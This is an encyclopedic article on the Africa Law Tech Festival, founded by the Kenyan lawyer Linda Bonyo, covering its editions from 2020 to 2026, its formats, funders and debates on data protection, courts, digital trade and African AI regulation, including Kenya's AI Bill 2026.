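# The Africa Law Tech Festival and its founder, Linda Bonyo

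## How the festival began and how it is organised

The Africa Law Tech Festival is a yearly conference on law, technology and digital policy, held mainly in Nairobi. The Kenyan lawyer Linda Bonyo started it in March 2020, and her organisation, the Lawyers Hub, runs it. Judges, practising lawyers, regulators, members of parliament, technology companies and campaigners attend panels, classes and drafting exercises on subjects such as data protection, digital identity, trade and artificial intelligence.

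Bonyo is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya who worked in immigration law before moving into technology. She told Waguma, in *Tech Shows the Way*, that she had wanted to be an economist, but her mother wanted her to be a lawyer. She began learning to code in 2011 and soon decided that she was not a natural programmer, but she remained interested. In 2017 she founded the Lawyers Hub. According to *Linda Bonyo*, a speaker's biography from Stanford Law School, it was first called the Lawyers Innovation Hub and originally aimed to support technology startups and get lawyers to work with people from other fields.

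Her later posts are mostly in AI and data policy. Harvard Kennedy School lists her as a Technology and Human Rights Fellow for 2026–27, with a project on visa regimes and the algorithmic vetting of travellers. She serves on the African Union's Artificial Intelligence Working Group, and in 2025 she joined a working group on data governance under the United Nations Commission on Science and Technology for Development. She also founded the Africa AI Policy Lab, a research programme that publishes on AI policy in African countries.

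The festival draws on several arms of the Lawyers Hub. A notice in TheNigeriaLawyer (2022), which ends with the organisation's description of itself, names the Africa Digital Policy Institute, the Africa Startup Law Accelerator and the Africa Law Tech Association. The institute runs the festival's classes, and the accelerator runs its startup showcase. The Lawyers Hub also convenes the Africa Legal Innovation Week, a separate event on technology in the justice system that outsiders sometimes confuse with the festival. For example, *The Africa Law Tech Festival 2023*, a calendar entry by CIPESA, a digital-rights organisation that has partnered with the festival, describes the Innovation Week under the festival's name.

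### The first festival, March 2020

The fullest account of the first festival is *Recap of the Africa Law Tech Festival*, published by the Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE). BAKE also took part in the festival, where its own James Wamathai spoke on the last day. *Africa Law Tech Conference* (Ongeri and Onyando, 2020), on the same blog, shares much of the recap's wording, so the two are effectively one source.

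The festival opened on Friday 6 March at the Sarit Centre, a Nairobi shopping and exhibition complex, with a day of introductory sessions that the organisers called an academy. The sessions covered data protection, democracy and technology, intellectual property, digital identity and AI. Speakers included people from Privacy International, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a Nairobi research centre on intellectual property.

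On the second day, the festival held the Nairobi round of the Global Legal Hackathon, a contest in which teams build a tool for a legal problem over one weekend. According to *Idea Night Leading to the Global Legal Hackathon*, the Lawyers Hub's invitation to a brainstorming evening beforehand, more than 50 cities in 25 countries took part on the same dates, and one winning team from each city sent a video demonstration to judges for an online semi-final. In Nairobi, the teams pitched to a panel that picked the best three. First place went to Ruby the Mediator, a simulation game that walks its user through a mediation. In *Ruby the Mediator*, Ongeri and Onyando explain that civil suits in Kenya are expensive and vexatious, and that a game could acquaint people with other ways of settling a dispute. The game was a prototype from a weekend contest, so it could only have aimed to reduce the courts'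 backlog, although BAKE credits it with doing so.

The festival returned to the Sarit Centre for its third day, Sunday 8 March, to hold the Africa Digital Rights Concert on International Women's Day. BAKE's *Lawyers Hub to host the African Digital Rights Concert* (2020) says the theme was "Online Safety for Her" and the aim was to raise public awareness of violence against women through technology: stalking, surveillance, harassment and the misuse of personal images. The rapper Juliani headed a bill that also included Lorna the Rapper and the KU Band. The hackathon's winners were announced at the concert.

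The conference itself followed at the Radisson Blu hotel in the Upper Hill district. On the first day, participants split into four groups to draft policy briefs. The second day covered the future of technology in law, with speakers including Noordin Haji, then Kenya's Director of Public Prosecutions, and Irungu Houghton of Amnesty International's Kenyan office. BAKE's *All systems are a go for the Africa Law and Technology Festival* (2020), published on the eve of the opening, listed three planned conference days, 9 to 11 March. The recap also gives 11 March as the festival's last day, but it describes only two conference days.

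### The editions since 2020

The organiser's archive and reports from the time give different dates for three editions. Lawyers Hub's *Africa Law Tech Festival*, the archive page, lists the first as 2–18 June 2020, the second as 5–9 June 2021 and the fourth as 12–13 July 2023. The 2020 date cannot be right, because BAKE had already covered the event in March. The archive lists the same days for the 2022 edition, which suggests a copying mistake. For 2021, the Kenyan news site HapaKenya gave 5–9 July in its preview, as did Bonyo (2021) in *Africa Law Tech Festival 2021*, an invitation she posted to a Kenyan mailing list. For 2023, the technology site Techweez (2023) and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights (2023) both gave 11–12 July. The list of partners on the archive page gives the same dates, and Tania's *Exploring the Intersection of Criminal Justice and Technology* describes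 a student club's visit on 11 July.

The details of the 2022 edition are harder to establish because it spread over two continents. TheNigeriaLawyer's notice listed a programme for 2–18 June: a concert and a two-day conference in Nairobi, a policy hackathon in Paris, and discussions in Accra, Cape Town, Lagos, Geneva, Brussels and London. BAKE's *Lawyers Hub Kenya launches Africa LawTech Festival 2022* (2022) describes the same programme but starts it on 5 June. *Economic development, digital trade and democracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022), a notice from France's public development finance institution, Agence Française de Développement (AFD), ends it on 16 June. The Paris dates are the firmest. The organiser's ticket page, Lawyers Hub's *AFRICA LAW TECH FESTIVAL 2022 "Policy Dialogue on AI" (Paris, France)*, covers 13 and 14 June at AFD's offices, and AFD announced a day-long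 conference there on the 14th, also open to online attendees. A photograph in PC Tech Magazine's *Lawyers Hub Will Gather a Wide Array of Players* (2023) shows a panel at the Nairobi leg. The plans for the other six cities come from advance announcements.

Fewer sources document the festival after 2023. The Lawyers Hub's archive is the only source for the dates and theme of the 2024 edition, though Silicon Africa's *Nairobi to Host This Year's Africa Law Tech Festival* (2025) counted the 2025 festival as the sixth, which fits only if there was one in 2024. That article was a preview and gave the 2025 dates as 15–16 July. Judiciary of Kenya's *Supreme Court Judge Isaac Lenaola speaks at the Africa Law Tech Festival* confirms that the 2025 festival went ahead, and reports the keynote that Lenaola delivered on behalf of Chief Justice Martha Koome. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain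 names, listed a meeting for 9–10 August 2026 in its events calendar. The entry, *Africa Tech Law Summit, Nairobi, Kenya*, uses a new name but includes the festival's usual description of itself.

| Year | Dates | Theme | Place | Format | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6–11 March | Tech Policy in the 4th Industrial Revolution | Nairobi | In person | BAKE |
| 2021 | 5–9 July | Digital Policy for Economic Growth | Online, with meetings in Kenya and Ghana | Mostly online | HapaKenya |
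| 2022 | 2–18 June (as announced) | Africa-Europe Artificial Intelligence Policy Dialogue | Nairobi and Paris, with other cities planned | In person and online | TheNigeriaLawyer |
| 2023 | 11–12 July | Digital Trade: Accelerating AfCFTA for a Single Digital Market | Nairobi | In person and online | Techweez |
| 2024 | 26–27 August | Artificial Intelligence and the Year of Education | Nairobi | Not stated | Lawyers Hub |
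| 2025 | 15–16 July (as announced) | Disruptions & Adjustments | Nairobi | In person | Silicon Africa |
| 2026 | 9–10 August (as listed) | None given | Nairobi | In person and online (as listed) | ICANN |

AfCFTA in the 2023 theme stands for the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement to lower trade barriers among African states. That year the Lawyers Hub also held smaller meetings in Cape Town, Paris and Brussels before the festival.

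### Formats and what they produce

Most of the programme consists of panels, which the organisers group into thematic tracks called summits. The 2021 festival had six summits, on subjects from internet access to digital currencies, and the 2023 festival had five, on e-commerce, data flows, digital infrastructure, climate trade, and AI and business. A typical panel brings together people who hold the same kind of office in different countries. Kabando (2023), in *Digital trade and AI regulation dominate Africa Law Tech Festival, 2023*, lists one with members of parliament from Malawi, Ghana, Tanzania and the European Union, another with the data protection commissioners of Kenya and Ghana, and a discussion among the leaders of twelve lawyers' associations. The main lasting product of a summit is its recording, and Lawyers Hub's *Legal Tech Video Library* offers past live streams.

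Masterclasses are smaller sessions under the Africa Digital Policy Institute, usually hosted by a partner organisation. In 2021 they took place on Zoom during the day, with panels on Twitter's audio service in the evenings, and the institute promised a certificate to anyone who attended all the masterclasses. Some are more like design exercises than lectures. In 2023 the Datasphere Initiative, which works on data governance, ran one on cross-border "sandboxes", supervised arrangements that let organisations from several countries try out a use of data before committing to permanent rules. After a short introduction to digital integration in Africa, participants moved into break-out rooms and followed six steps to design a sandbox for a problem assigned by the hosts. Each group was then to present its design to the others.

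According to the Lawyers Hub's archive, the Law Society of Kenya, the country's bar association, has awarded Kenyan lawyers continuing professional development credits for taking part in the festival. These credits record the further training a practising lawyer has completed.

In policy co-creation, participants divide into groups, and each group writes a short policy brief. The 2020 groups covered taxation of the digital economy, digital identity and data governance, migration, and AI. In her 2021 invitation, Bonyo lists the results among the Lawyers Hub's achievements, calling them "key policy briefs for the African Continent". Ongeri and Onyando describe a more modest exercise within a two-day conference, which leaves little time for research or for consulting anyone not attending.

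In a policy hackathon, teams work to a deadline and compete before judges to propose a rule, a policy or a tool for a set problem. The 2022 Paris hackathon was meant to end in an AI policy roadmap for Africa. Under the call for entrants, *AFRICA LAW TECH FESTIVAL 2022 "Policy Dialogue on AI" (Paris, France)*, teams were to look for uses of AI in digital trade and the running of elections. The 2023 contest had a policy side and a technical side, and much of it concerned an imagined online observatory of African digital trade. Teams had to work out what data the observatory would need, how AI could check the credibility of its sources, and how it could automatically update a list of African AI rules. Kabando counted about ten pitches, including an AI translator for trade documents, and reports a cash prize of up to 5,000 US dollars for the top three groups, but does not name the winners.

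At the startup showcase, or "startup alley", young companies present themselves to lawyers and regulators. The showcase is part of the accelerator, which Innovation Village describes as a 12-week course that offers training in legal strategy and preparation for investors to startups that have not yet raised their first substantial investment.

The awards began in 2020. Candidates chose a category and applied through an online form between 15 and 25 February, according to VC4A's *Africa Law Tech Awards 2020*. By 2023 the awards had their own gala dinner and seven categories reflecting that year's trade theme, including prizes for a cross-border payment service, a telecoms company, a government agency and a bar association. The concert opened the 2022 programme and was planned again for 2023 and 2025. Online privacy was added to its subjects, which already included violence against women.

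The Lawyers Hub has also used the festival to publish its own research. Around the 2023 edition, it launched two reports, one on the state of legal technology in Africa and one on AI in African courts.

### Funders and partners

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, supported the festival from the start. Its representative Robert Karanja spoke of a third year of support in 2022, according to TheNigeriaLawyer's notice. Mozilla sent speakers in 2020, sponsored the 2021 edition, and through its foundation became a founding member of the Africa Law Tech Association. Kabando writes that the Lawyers Hub has organised the festival since 2020 in partnership with Mozilla, the philanthropic organisation Luminate and AFD. This list probably combines partners from different years, because the accounts from 2020 credit Omidyar Network, and AFD describes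 its involvement in its own notice as part of the 2022 programme.

| Year | Funders and partners | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Omidyar Network; for the hackathon also HiiL (a Dutch justice organisation) and Moringa School (a Nairobi coding school) | BAKE |
| 2021 | Kenya's Ministry of ICT, Omidyar Network, Safaricom, Amnesty International Kenya, Mozilla, ICANN, the Kenyan section of the International Commission of Jurists, APC, Internews, CIPESA, Tony Blair Institute | HapaKenya |
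| 2022 | Omidyar Network; AFD | TheNigeriaLawyer; AFD |
| 2023 | Mozilla, Luminate, AFD; GIZ (Germany's development agency), Open Society Foundations, McCourt Institute, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, Centre for Human Rights; iNTAKA for the Cape Town meeting | Kabando; Lawyers Hub |

The Lawyers Hub's archive lists partners for 2023 but not for 2024, and the accounts of the 2025 edition name no funders. The partner lists do not include amounts or separate organisations that paid from those that may have provided only a speaker or the use of their name.

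Several partners also had a direct interest in what the panels discussed. Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms operator, sponsored the 2021 edition, which included debates on internet access and digital taxes, and hosted one of its masterclasses. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which enforces Kenya's law on personal data, was a partner in 2023, and its head, Immaculate Kassait, sat on a panel about data and trade. This partnership gives lawyers and startups unusually close access to the regulator, but it also makes harsh public criticism of the regulator less likely at the festival.

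## What speakers have said about data protection, digital rights, courts and trade

Published accounts of the festival usually give a session's title, its speakers and a sentence or two about their arguments. The longer accounts mostly come from organisations that ran a session or employed a speaker, and they rarely mention any reply to what the speakers said.

### Data protection

One of the four groups that drafted policy briefs in 2020 worked on digital identity and data governance. A digital identity system ties each person to an official record that government offices and companies can check. The group included people from Kenya and Nigeria, which both had such systems. Ongeri and Onyando, who took part in the exercise, report four concerns: the systems' technical requirements, their effect on privacy, whether they included everyone, and how little people knew about data privacy. People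 who cannot enrol may be unable to get any service that requires an identity number. Ongeri and Onyando do not report what the group wanted governments to do about exclusion.

These questions came up again when Kenya prepared Maisha Namba, a new digital identity programme. According to Lawyers Hub's *Legal Tech Insights*, the new card will replace the national ID and link to a number that each person receives at birth. The Lawyers Hub discussed the plan with civil society groups at a breakfast meeting organised by the Ministry of Interior. According to *Time for a new digital dawn?*, Irungu Houghton proposed at a government breakfast meeting a working group of ministries, the data protection authority and others, with a review of the programme in September 2023.

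At the 2023 festival, Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's data commissioner, shared a panel on digital trade and the alliances open to African countries with Patricia Poku of Ghana. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline identifies Poku as Patricia Adusei-Poku, executive director of Ghana's Data Protection Commission. Kabando gives only the panel's title and the speakers' names. Their views on working together would have been useful because a company that moves customer data between Accra and Nairobi may have to satisfy both regulators. Open Society Foundations also led a masterclass at the festival on taking data rights to court, which included a review of notable rulings on digital markets.

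Participants in the workshop on cross-border sandboxes on 12 July 2023 followed a guide published by the Datasphere Initiative, *Sandboxes for data* (2022). The word "sandbox" comes from software, where programmers run new code in a closed environment so that a fault cannot damage the wider system. Financial regulators adapted the idea to test new products under supervision. *Sandboxes for data* describes two types. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a technology or a use of data for a limited time while the regulator advises on how the law applies and sometimes relaxes it. An operational sandbox holds actual data, which one organisation hosts and several others use.

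A cross-border sandbox would help when a company faces the laws of several countries at once and does not know how each of them applies. The guide sets out six steps for designing one:

1. Choose the partners and the issue. It is easier to start with regulators who have similar laws and already know each other. They then write down the exact question that the trial should answer.
2. Set the goals. Each regulator explains how far it can relax its rules during the trial, and whether it wants to clarify the law or change it. One sample goal is for two regulators to take three innovations through the sandbox within 24 months.
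3. Decide who takes part. Senior regulators make the decisions and companies bring the innovations. Where personal data is involved, the partners also consult people who can speak for those the data describes, such as civil society groups or academics.
4. Agree on the format, length and funding. Regulators estimate the staff time they need and decide whether companies should pay. Fees could keep out the new firms that have most to gain from a sandbox.
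5. Deal with risks and gaps in knowledge. A regulator usually knows less about a technology than the company that built it, and less still about a foreign market. The partners also have to settle who is liable if data leaks, and how each country will enforce the company's commitments.
6. Choose how to judge the results. There have been too few data sandboxes for statistical comparison, so the guide mostly suggests questions, such as whether other regulators could use the findings.

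Justin Bryant, who leads the Datasphere Initiative's sandbox work, was the listed speaker. The Datasphere Initiative's *Africa Forum on Sandboxes for Data Inaugural Workshop* (2023) says local partners also gave their views, but it does not describe the problems the groups received or the sandboxes they designed.

The break-out exercise could teach people how to plan a sandbox, but it could not settle the hardest questions, such as how much flexibility a regulator's own law allows or whether two countries would enforce the same conditions. The guide leaves cross-border compliance and binding commitments as open questions. According to the guide, sandboxes also take a lot of resources, can increase risk and are hard to scale up. When the guide came out in 2022, no fully operational cross-border regulatory sandbox for data existed.

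The workshop was also the start of a continuing forum on the subject, which the Datasphere Initiative announced the same day with funding from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The Datasphere Initiative's *Launch of the Africa Forum on Sandboxes for Data* (2023) lists the Lawyers Hub and the African Development Bank among the partners. The forum has since held regulatory roundtables and sector working groups, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025).

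### Digital rights

At the 2020 concert, the organisers presented digital rights as a matter of personal safety. BAKE reports that the event covered violence against sexual minorities as well as women. The audience heard jazz, soul, spoken word and genge, a Kenyan style of hip-hop. The concert was meant for families and was intended to make digital rights easier to understand. At the end of the festival, participants agreed that people could join debates about digital rights only if someone explained the subject simply.

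Houghton spoke at the conference a few days later and stressed data protection, privacy and democratic participation. On the same day, Noordin Haji, the Director of Public Prosecutions, argued that technology could help bring justice to everyone, but only if people used it responsibly. This leaves open who decides what counts as responsible use, particularly when the user is the state. James Wamathai of BAKE talked about strategic litigation, a way to challenge the state by bringing a court case to change or defend the law for everyone. He described the steps BAKE had taken to uphold the constitution, especially freedom of expression and of the media.

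The organisers had more specific aims for 2021. According to HapaKenya's preview, they wanted an open internet where people could express themselves freely, without shutdowns that limit democratic rights or promote "digital authoritarianism". They also wanted people to be able to choose whether to share their digital identities. That goes further than the 2020 group's concerns, since such a choice is hard to combine with an identity system that everyone has to use. Their other aims were cheaper internet access and taxes that would not hold back small businesses.

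The organisers set these aims before the event, so they do not show what the panels concluded. The aim on shutdowns concerned governments, which order them, and telecoms companies, which carry them out. Institutions of both kinds sponsored the festival that year.

### Courts

CIPESA's 2021 masterclass covered lawyers, courts and access to justice during the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments suspended in-person hearings and many courts moved online. In a write-up published by CIPESA, the Lawyers Hub argued that a country's constitution can provide the basis for online justice. It gave the example of Nigeria, where the Supreme Court dismissed suits by Lagos and Ekiti states over virtual courts in July 2020. By December 2020, at least 20 African states had adopted electronic filing and virtual hearings, but this figure does not show how many courts or cases had moved online.

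Most of the masterclass was about the people whom virtual courts could leave out. A hearing by video saves a journey to court, but each party needs a device, a connection and electricity. According to an Alliance for Affordable Internet estimate cited in the write-up, a smart device in Africa cost about 62.8% of a person's monthly income in 2020, the highest share in the world. Urban homes were twice as likely as rural homes to have internet access. Prisons and other parts of the justice system also needed reliable connections. According to the write-up, moving courts online without dealing with these problems would be discriminatory and would violate the right of access to justice.

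Taxes made the problem worse. Uganda replaced a daily social media tax with a 12% excise duty on internet use in 2021, and Kenya raised its own duty on internet services from 15% to 20%. Litigants would pay these taxes directly or indirectly. The courts also had costs. Uganda's judiciary got help from the United Nations Development Programme to buy Zoom licences, and Kenya's relied on the ICT ministry for licences and technical staff. Poor equipment and unreliable electricity had slowed Kenya's earlier attempts at electronic filing.

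The write-up also cites a 152.9% rise in cybercrime in Kenya during the pandemic and a forecast that more than 200 million jobs in Africa will require digital skills by 2030. Neither figure is about courts, so both are weaker evidence for the argument than the cost of devices, which directly affects whether someone can attend a virtual hearing. The write-up recommends licensing policies and laws that encourage investment in internet access.

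Four years later, Justice Isaac Lenaola, who chairs the committee responsible for the courts' case management system, gave the keynote on behalf of Chief Justice Martha Koome. According to the Judiciary of Kenya, he told the 2025 festival that "courts are not only temples of justice, but also nodes in a digital ecosystem", and that the Judiciary could not stay outside the digital transformation. The speech covered disruption in the courts, the effects of technology on court users, the Judiciary's role in adopting it, and future access to justice, but the Judiciary published these topics only as headings, without the arguments under them.

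Koome's own speech a month earlier helps explain the remark about a digital ecosystem. On 13 June 2025, at the launch of a project to install local computer networks in 42 court stations, she asked for the Judiciary to be included in planning national ICT projects, according to Judiciary of Kenya's *CJ Koome urges inclusion of Judiciary in national ICT projects* (2025). Courts depend on networks and systems that other parts of government plan and pay for, so they have a practical reason to want a say. Lenaola's committee has also discussed going fully paperless and improving digital accessibility, according to Judiciary of Kenya's *Committee meets to deliberate key strategic priorities*. The new networks address the courts' own lack of equipment, which the 2021 masterclass had raised, but not the price of a phone or data for the person on the other end of the call.

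### Trade

Tax was the first trade question the festival took up. In 2020, a drafting group looked at companies that earn money in African countries without an office there. Tax rules often depend on a "permanent establishment", a fixed place of business in the country, so a large data company with no local presence could move its profits to a low-tax jurisdiction. The group asked for new definitions of the digital economy, training for tax officials and tax incentives for small online businesses. It also found too little data to define the digital economy in Africa. The group on migration favoured free movement across the continent, but saw slow visa processes and distrust between countries as obstacles.

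The 2023 festival was about a single digital market under the AfCFTA, in which businesses could sell online across African borders under compatible rules on data, payments and consumer rights. The opening speakers repeated the point that African countries could not trade successfully with each other if people could not travel freely. They also raised the shortage of African venture capital, and Kabando reports a claim that fewer than 10% of startups in Kenya are "actually African". Kabando gives no source for the figure and does not explain whether "African" refers to the founders, the owners or the place of registration.

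The legislators' panel discussed the role of national parliaments in turning a trade agreement into law. Twelve leaders of lawyers' associations discussed doing business across Africa. Seven of them represented bars in West and Central Africa, so the festival drew speakers from well beyond Kenya and its neighbours. Kabando does not report what either group argued.

Alison Gillwald, executive director of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, made the most developed argument about the single market. She thought the AfCFTA could reduce some of the historical inequality within Africa, and between Africa and the rest of the world, but only if countries first dealt with basic gaps. Research ICT Africa's *Transforming Africa's digital landscape at the Africa Law Tech Festival 2023* reports that she wanted governments to look at data governance as a whole, including non-personal data. Data protection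 law covers information about identifiable people, but generally not data such as crop yields or cargo ship movements, which can be very valuable to traders. A country with only a data protection law may therefore have no rules on who can use or profit from that data.

Gillwald also argued that a single market depends on trust, and that people would trust it more if they knew more about how governments manage data. She thought it crucial for each country to control its own data. But countries differ in infrastructure and skills, so she urged them to recognise their weak points and cooperate to protect their citizens. Bright Gameli, another speaker, also argued for raising awareness to build trust in digital trade.

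According to Kabando, Gillwald also called it unprogressive for the African Union to adopt World Trade Organization (WTO) policy instead of a more transparent framework built on trust. Her institute's account does not mention this, and Kabando does not say which policy she meant. The likely background is the WTO's negotiations on electronic commerce. African countries had not been very active in these talks, according to the South African Institute of International Affairs, or SAIIA (2022), while smaller groups of like-minded members were negotiating new rules. If the African Union followed those rules, its members would be accepting terms that most had little part in writing.

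The AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol, which was still under negotiation at the time of the festival, offers a way to test her concern. Article 24 stops a state from demanding access to a program's source code as a condition for its import, sale or use. AfriSIG's *Aligning the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol with Africas Data Justice Agenda* places this article next to a very similar clause from the WTO talks. The WTO draft includes a possible softening phrase, "to the extent practicable", that the opening paragraph of Article 24 lacks. Such a rule could make it harder for a regulator to check how, for instance, a lending app decides who gets a loan.

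But one similar clause does not make the whole protocol a copy. In *Digital economy at a crossroads*, written ahead of the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026, von der Weid, Görgen and Maciel present the protocol as an alternative model for governing the digital economy. Gillwald's objection therefore seems stronger against particular clauses than against the African approach as a whole.

Hanani Hlomani, a research fellow at the same institute, spoke on the second day about digital public infrastructure. This means shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which other services can run. He saw the lack of trust in public institutions and between governments as a major barrier. These systems also need a large share of the population to be online, and many Africans cannot afford data or devices. Hlomani called for integrated infrastructure across the continent and common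 policies that would let national systems work together.

The cost figures from the 2021 masterclass support his point about access. His proposal for integration is harder to reconcile with the 2020 identity group's concerns, because linking national systems would let more institutions see a person's records, and a mistake or leak could spread further. Research ICT Africa's account of the workshop does not mention anyone raising this objection. Co-Develop, a fund that promotes digital public infrastructure, co-hosted the event.

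## What the festival has said about regulating AI

AI was one of four drafting topics at the first festival and the main theme in 2022 and 2024. The Lawyers Hub at first urged African lawyers to study European technology law, and later asked for a share in writing the rules.

### The 2020 working group

According to Ongeri and Onyando, the AI group found a gap in AI legislation and little knowledge of the technology across the continent. It was more enthusiastic about what machine learning could do in everyday life. Its main example was surveillance, which it credited with cutting crime, improving services and raising the quality of life of "many minority individuals".

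Ongeri and Onyando cite no study, city or police force to support this claim. It was also at odds with the organisers' view at the concert a day earlier, when they counted surveillance among the ways people use technology against women. Whether cameras and face recognition protect minorities or harm them depends a good deal on who runs the system and whom it misidentifies.

The Lawyers Hub later took a warier view in *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* (2024), a survey for Bonyo's Africa AI Policy Lab. The survey names Zimbabwe, Uganda and Ethiopia as users of Chinese telecoms equipment that monitors citizens' communications. It also says that Zimbabwe obtained mass facial recognition from a Chinese company and sent images of its citizens to China in return.

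### Learning from Europe, 2022

The 2022 festival was an AI policy dialogue between Africa and Europe. Bonyo and Fadia Elgharib explained the thinking behind it in a session at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The session's description, *Meet the AfricaLaw Tech Festival!*, begins with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in 2018. More African countries then passed similar laws and created authorities to enforce them. Bonyo and Elgharib saw this as the Brussels Effect, the tendency of other countries and foreign companies to copy or follow EU rules.

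The EU was then discussing an AI Act, and Bonyo and Elgharib expected its "ripple effect" to reach African policy and courts in the following months and years. They thought African policymakers, lawyers and startups therefore needed to see how Europe makes its laws, including the infrastructure, technology industry and policy process behind them, and to use these as a benchmark. They also wanted to build alliances between African and European civil society groups, and to bring European development agencies together with the continental bodies drafting Africa's own frameworks on data, innovation and the digital economy.

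The evidence from data protection is weaker than the session description suggests. More laws after 2018 do not prove that the GDPR caused them, and African lawmaking on data protection started earlier. Lawyers Hub lists a Senegalese data protection law from 2008 and an African Union convention on cybersecurity and personal data, drafted in 2011 and adopted in 2014. Europe may have influenced those too, since the EU had a data protection directive from 1995, but that influence would be longer-running and less direct than the one Bonyo and Elgharib described.

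The term "Brussels Effect" also covers two processes. In one, a parliament copies an EU law, which is what the re:publica session was mostly about. In the other, a company follows EU rules, wherever it is based, because it wants to sell in Europe, which is how *The AI Scramble* (Gichana, 2026) explains the term. A Kenyan company with European customers has to follow the AI Act even if African parliaments choose not to copy it.

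The Paris conference on 14 June covered the economic and political sides of the dialogue. AFD wanted it to identify good practice, bring together technology policy leaders from both continents and find common ground on AI's effects on democracy and the economy. The Paris hackathon had a more concrete goal, the AI policy roadmap that TheNigeriaLawyer had announced. The teams looked for uses of AI in trade and elections, which was a poor fit for that goal. Useful applications could inform a roadmap but would not determine which uses to restrict or who should enforce the limits.

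Two years later, in July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed the union's Continental AI Strategy, which calls on member states to write national strategies and build the capacity to manage AI's risks.

### Gill's proposal and the 2023 hackathon

On 3 April 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the University of Cape Town hosted "GPT-4 and the Law", a preliminary event for the festival. Lawyers Hub lists the event in its archive.

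At the main festival in July, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, gave the keynote and launched the hackathon. Kabando reports that Gill proposed an AI governing body to protect human rights, but does not say what powers it would have or who would sit on it.

The UN has since built institutions for advice and discussion. Lawyers Hub's *Africa AI Policy Monthly Review* (2024) reported that in September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI proposed an international scientific panel, a global effort to build AI skills and institutions, and a standard framework for AI data. In 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue was held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and Bonyo co-chaired its human rights group, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a company or ban a system,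 so if Gill meant a regulator, the UN still does not have one.

The hackathon that Gill launched was mostly about using AI as a tool. Kabando lists possible uses in customs procedures, trade paperwork, supply chains, market analysis and checks on whether companies follow AfCFTA rules. Only one of the set problems was directly about governing AI: "What is the AI governance framework on digital trade in Africa?" Another was how AI could keep a list of African rules up to date, with "34 AI regulation acts in Africa" as the example.

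That number cannot refer to laws written specifically for AI, because a year later Lawyers Hub found that no African country had a dedicated AI law. Nine had national AI policies or strategies, and thirteen had set up some kind of expert body. Mauritius had a law directly concerning AI, but it covered only financial services.

The hackathon's figure of 34 may be a count of countries with data protection laws. The 2024 survey divides the laws of 36 countries into 25 that give people limited protection against automated processing, three that give partial protection and eight that do not appear to regulate it. That total is close to 34, so the hackathon may have used a similar list from a year earlier. These laws matter for AI because they can restrict decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, such as a lender's automatic refusal of a loan. But they mostly don't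 cover questions such as how a developer should test a system before release. The survey is also inconsistent about some of these laws. Its text puts Senegal, Mali and Côte d'Ivoire among the eight countries with no rules on automated processing, but its table of West African countries marks all three as having data laws that address AI.

The same loose counting appears in the legislative tracker of the *Monthly Review*, which the Africa AI Policy Lab launched in September 2024. Under "AI Bills, Laws, & Regulations", Lawyers Hub lists six items, none of which is an AI law. They include guidelines for Nigerian lawyers, a planned Zambian strategy and an Egyptian system that transcribes court hearings. The tracker is still useful for following policy, but counting its entries would overstate how much binding regulation exists. The Lab also produces an Africa AI Governance Index.

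### The 2024 theme and the "copying syndrome"

The festival's theme in August 2024 was "Artificial Intelligence and the Year of Education", which drew on the African Union's theme for that year. Lawyers Hub names no sessions or speakers for that edition.

The five-year survey, published the same month, shows the organisation's thinking more clearly, although it does not record what speakers said at the festival. It recommends a varied AI curriculum for all levels of society, and training for people whom the technology industry usually leaves out. These recommendations address the 2020 group's concern about low public knowledge. The survey also finds a shortage of expertise among legislators, since most African AI specialists work in the private sector.

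The survey is more critical of copying European laws than the 2022 re:publica session was. Lawyers Hub describes a "copying syndrome" in which African countries reproduce rules such as the GDPR without adapting them. It says the resulting laws fail to meet local needs, assume resources that regulators do not have and can keep countries dependent on foreign standards. Two years earlier, Bonyo and Elgharib had treated the spread of GDPR-like laws mainly as something to prepare for, and as a reason to study Europe more closely. The two positions are compatible, because a lawyer who understands why a European rule exists is better able to judge whether it would work in Kenya.

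The survey recommends "a consistent and high level of protection across the continent" and uniform obligations that prevent differences between countries from hindering the circulation of AI. Although the survey criticizes copying, this recommendation closely follows the wording of an opening paragraph of the EU AI Act, with Africa in place of the Union. The EU can impose uniform obligations because it has a common legislature and a court whose decisions bind its members, but the African Union cannot legislate for its members in the same way.

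### Kenya's AI Bill

Kenya is the clearest test of the 2022 prediction. Earlier proposals there were narrower. A 2023 bill would have created a professional society for robotics and AI, with fines or prison for businesses that failed to register. In July 2024 the National Assembly debated a motion urging the government to write a regulatory framework.

The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 went much further. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored it, and it had its first reading on 2 April 2026. According to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an independent AI Commissioner would sort systems into four classes:

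- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that pose severe threats. Deploying one would be an offence, apart from exceptions set out in regulations.
- **High risk:** systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
- **Limited risk:** systems with moderate risks.
- **Minimal risk:** systems with negligible risks.

Anyone providing or deploying a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights beforehand, keep records of its data, and make its decisions traceable and explainable. The commissioner would keep a public register of these systems and run sandboxes for testing new ones.

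The four levels match those of the EU AI Act, and CIO Africa's *Kenya tables AI bill proposing regulator risk rules and penalties* also describes the bill as aligned with the EU's approach. So the EU influence that Bonyo and Elgharib predicted reached a national parliament about four years later.

The Kenyan bill departs from the EU Act, however, by naming whole sectors as high-risk rather than listing particular uses. Read literally, it would put an app that diagnoses plant disease from a farmer's photograph in the same class as software that screens job applicants, unless later regulations separated them. The bill would also require companies whose systems affect employment to assess possible job losses and help retrain workers.

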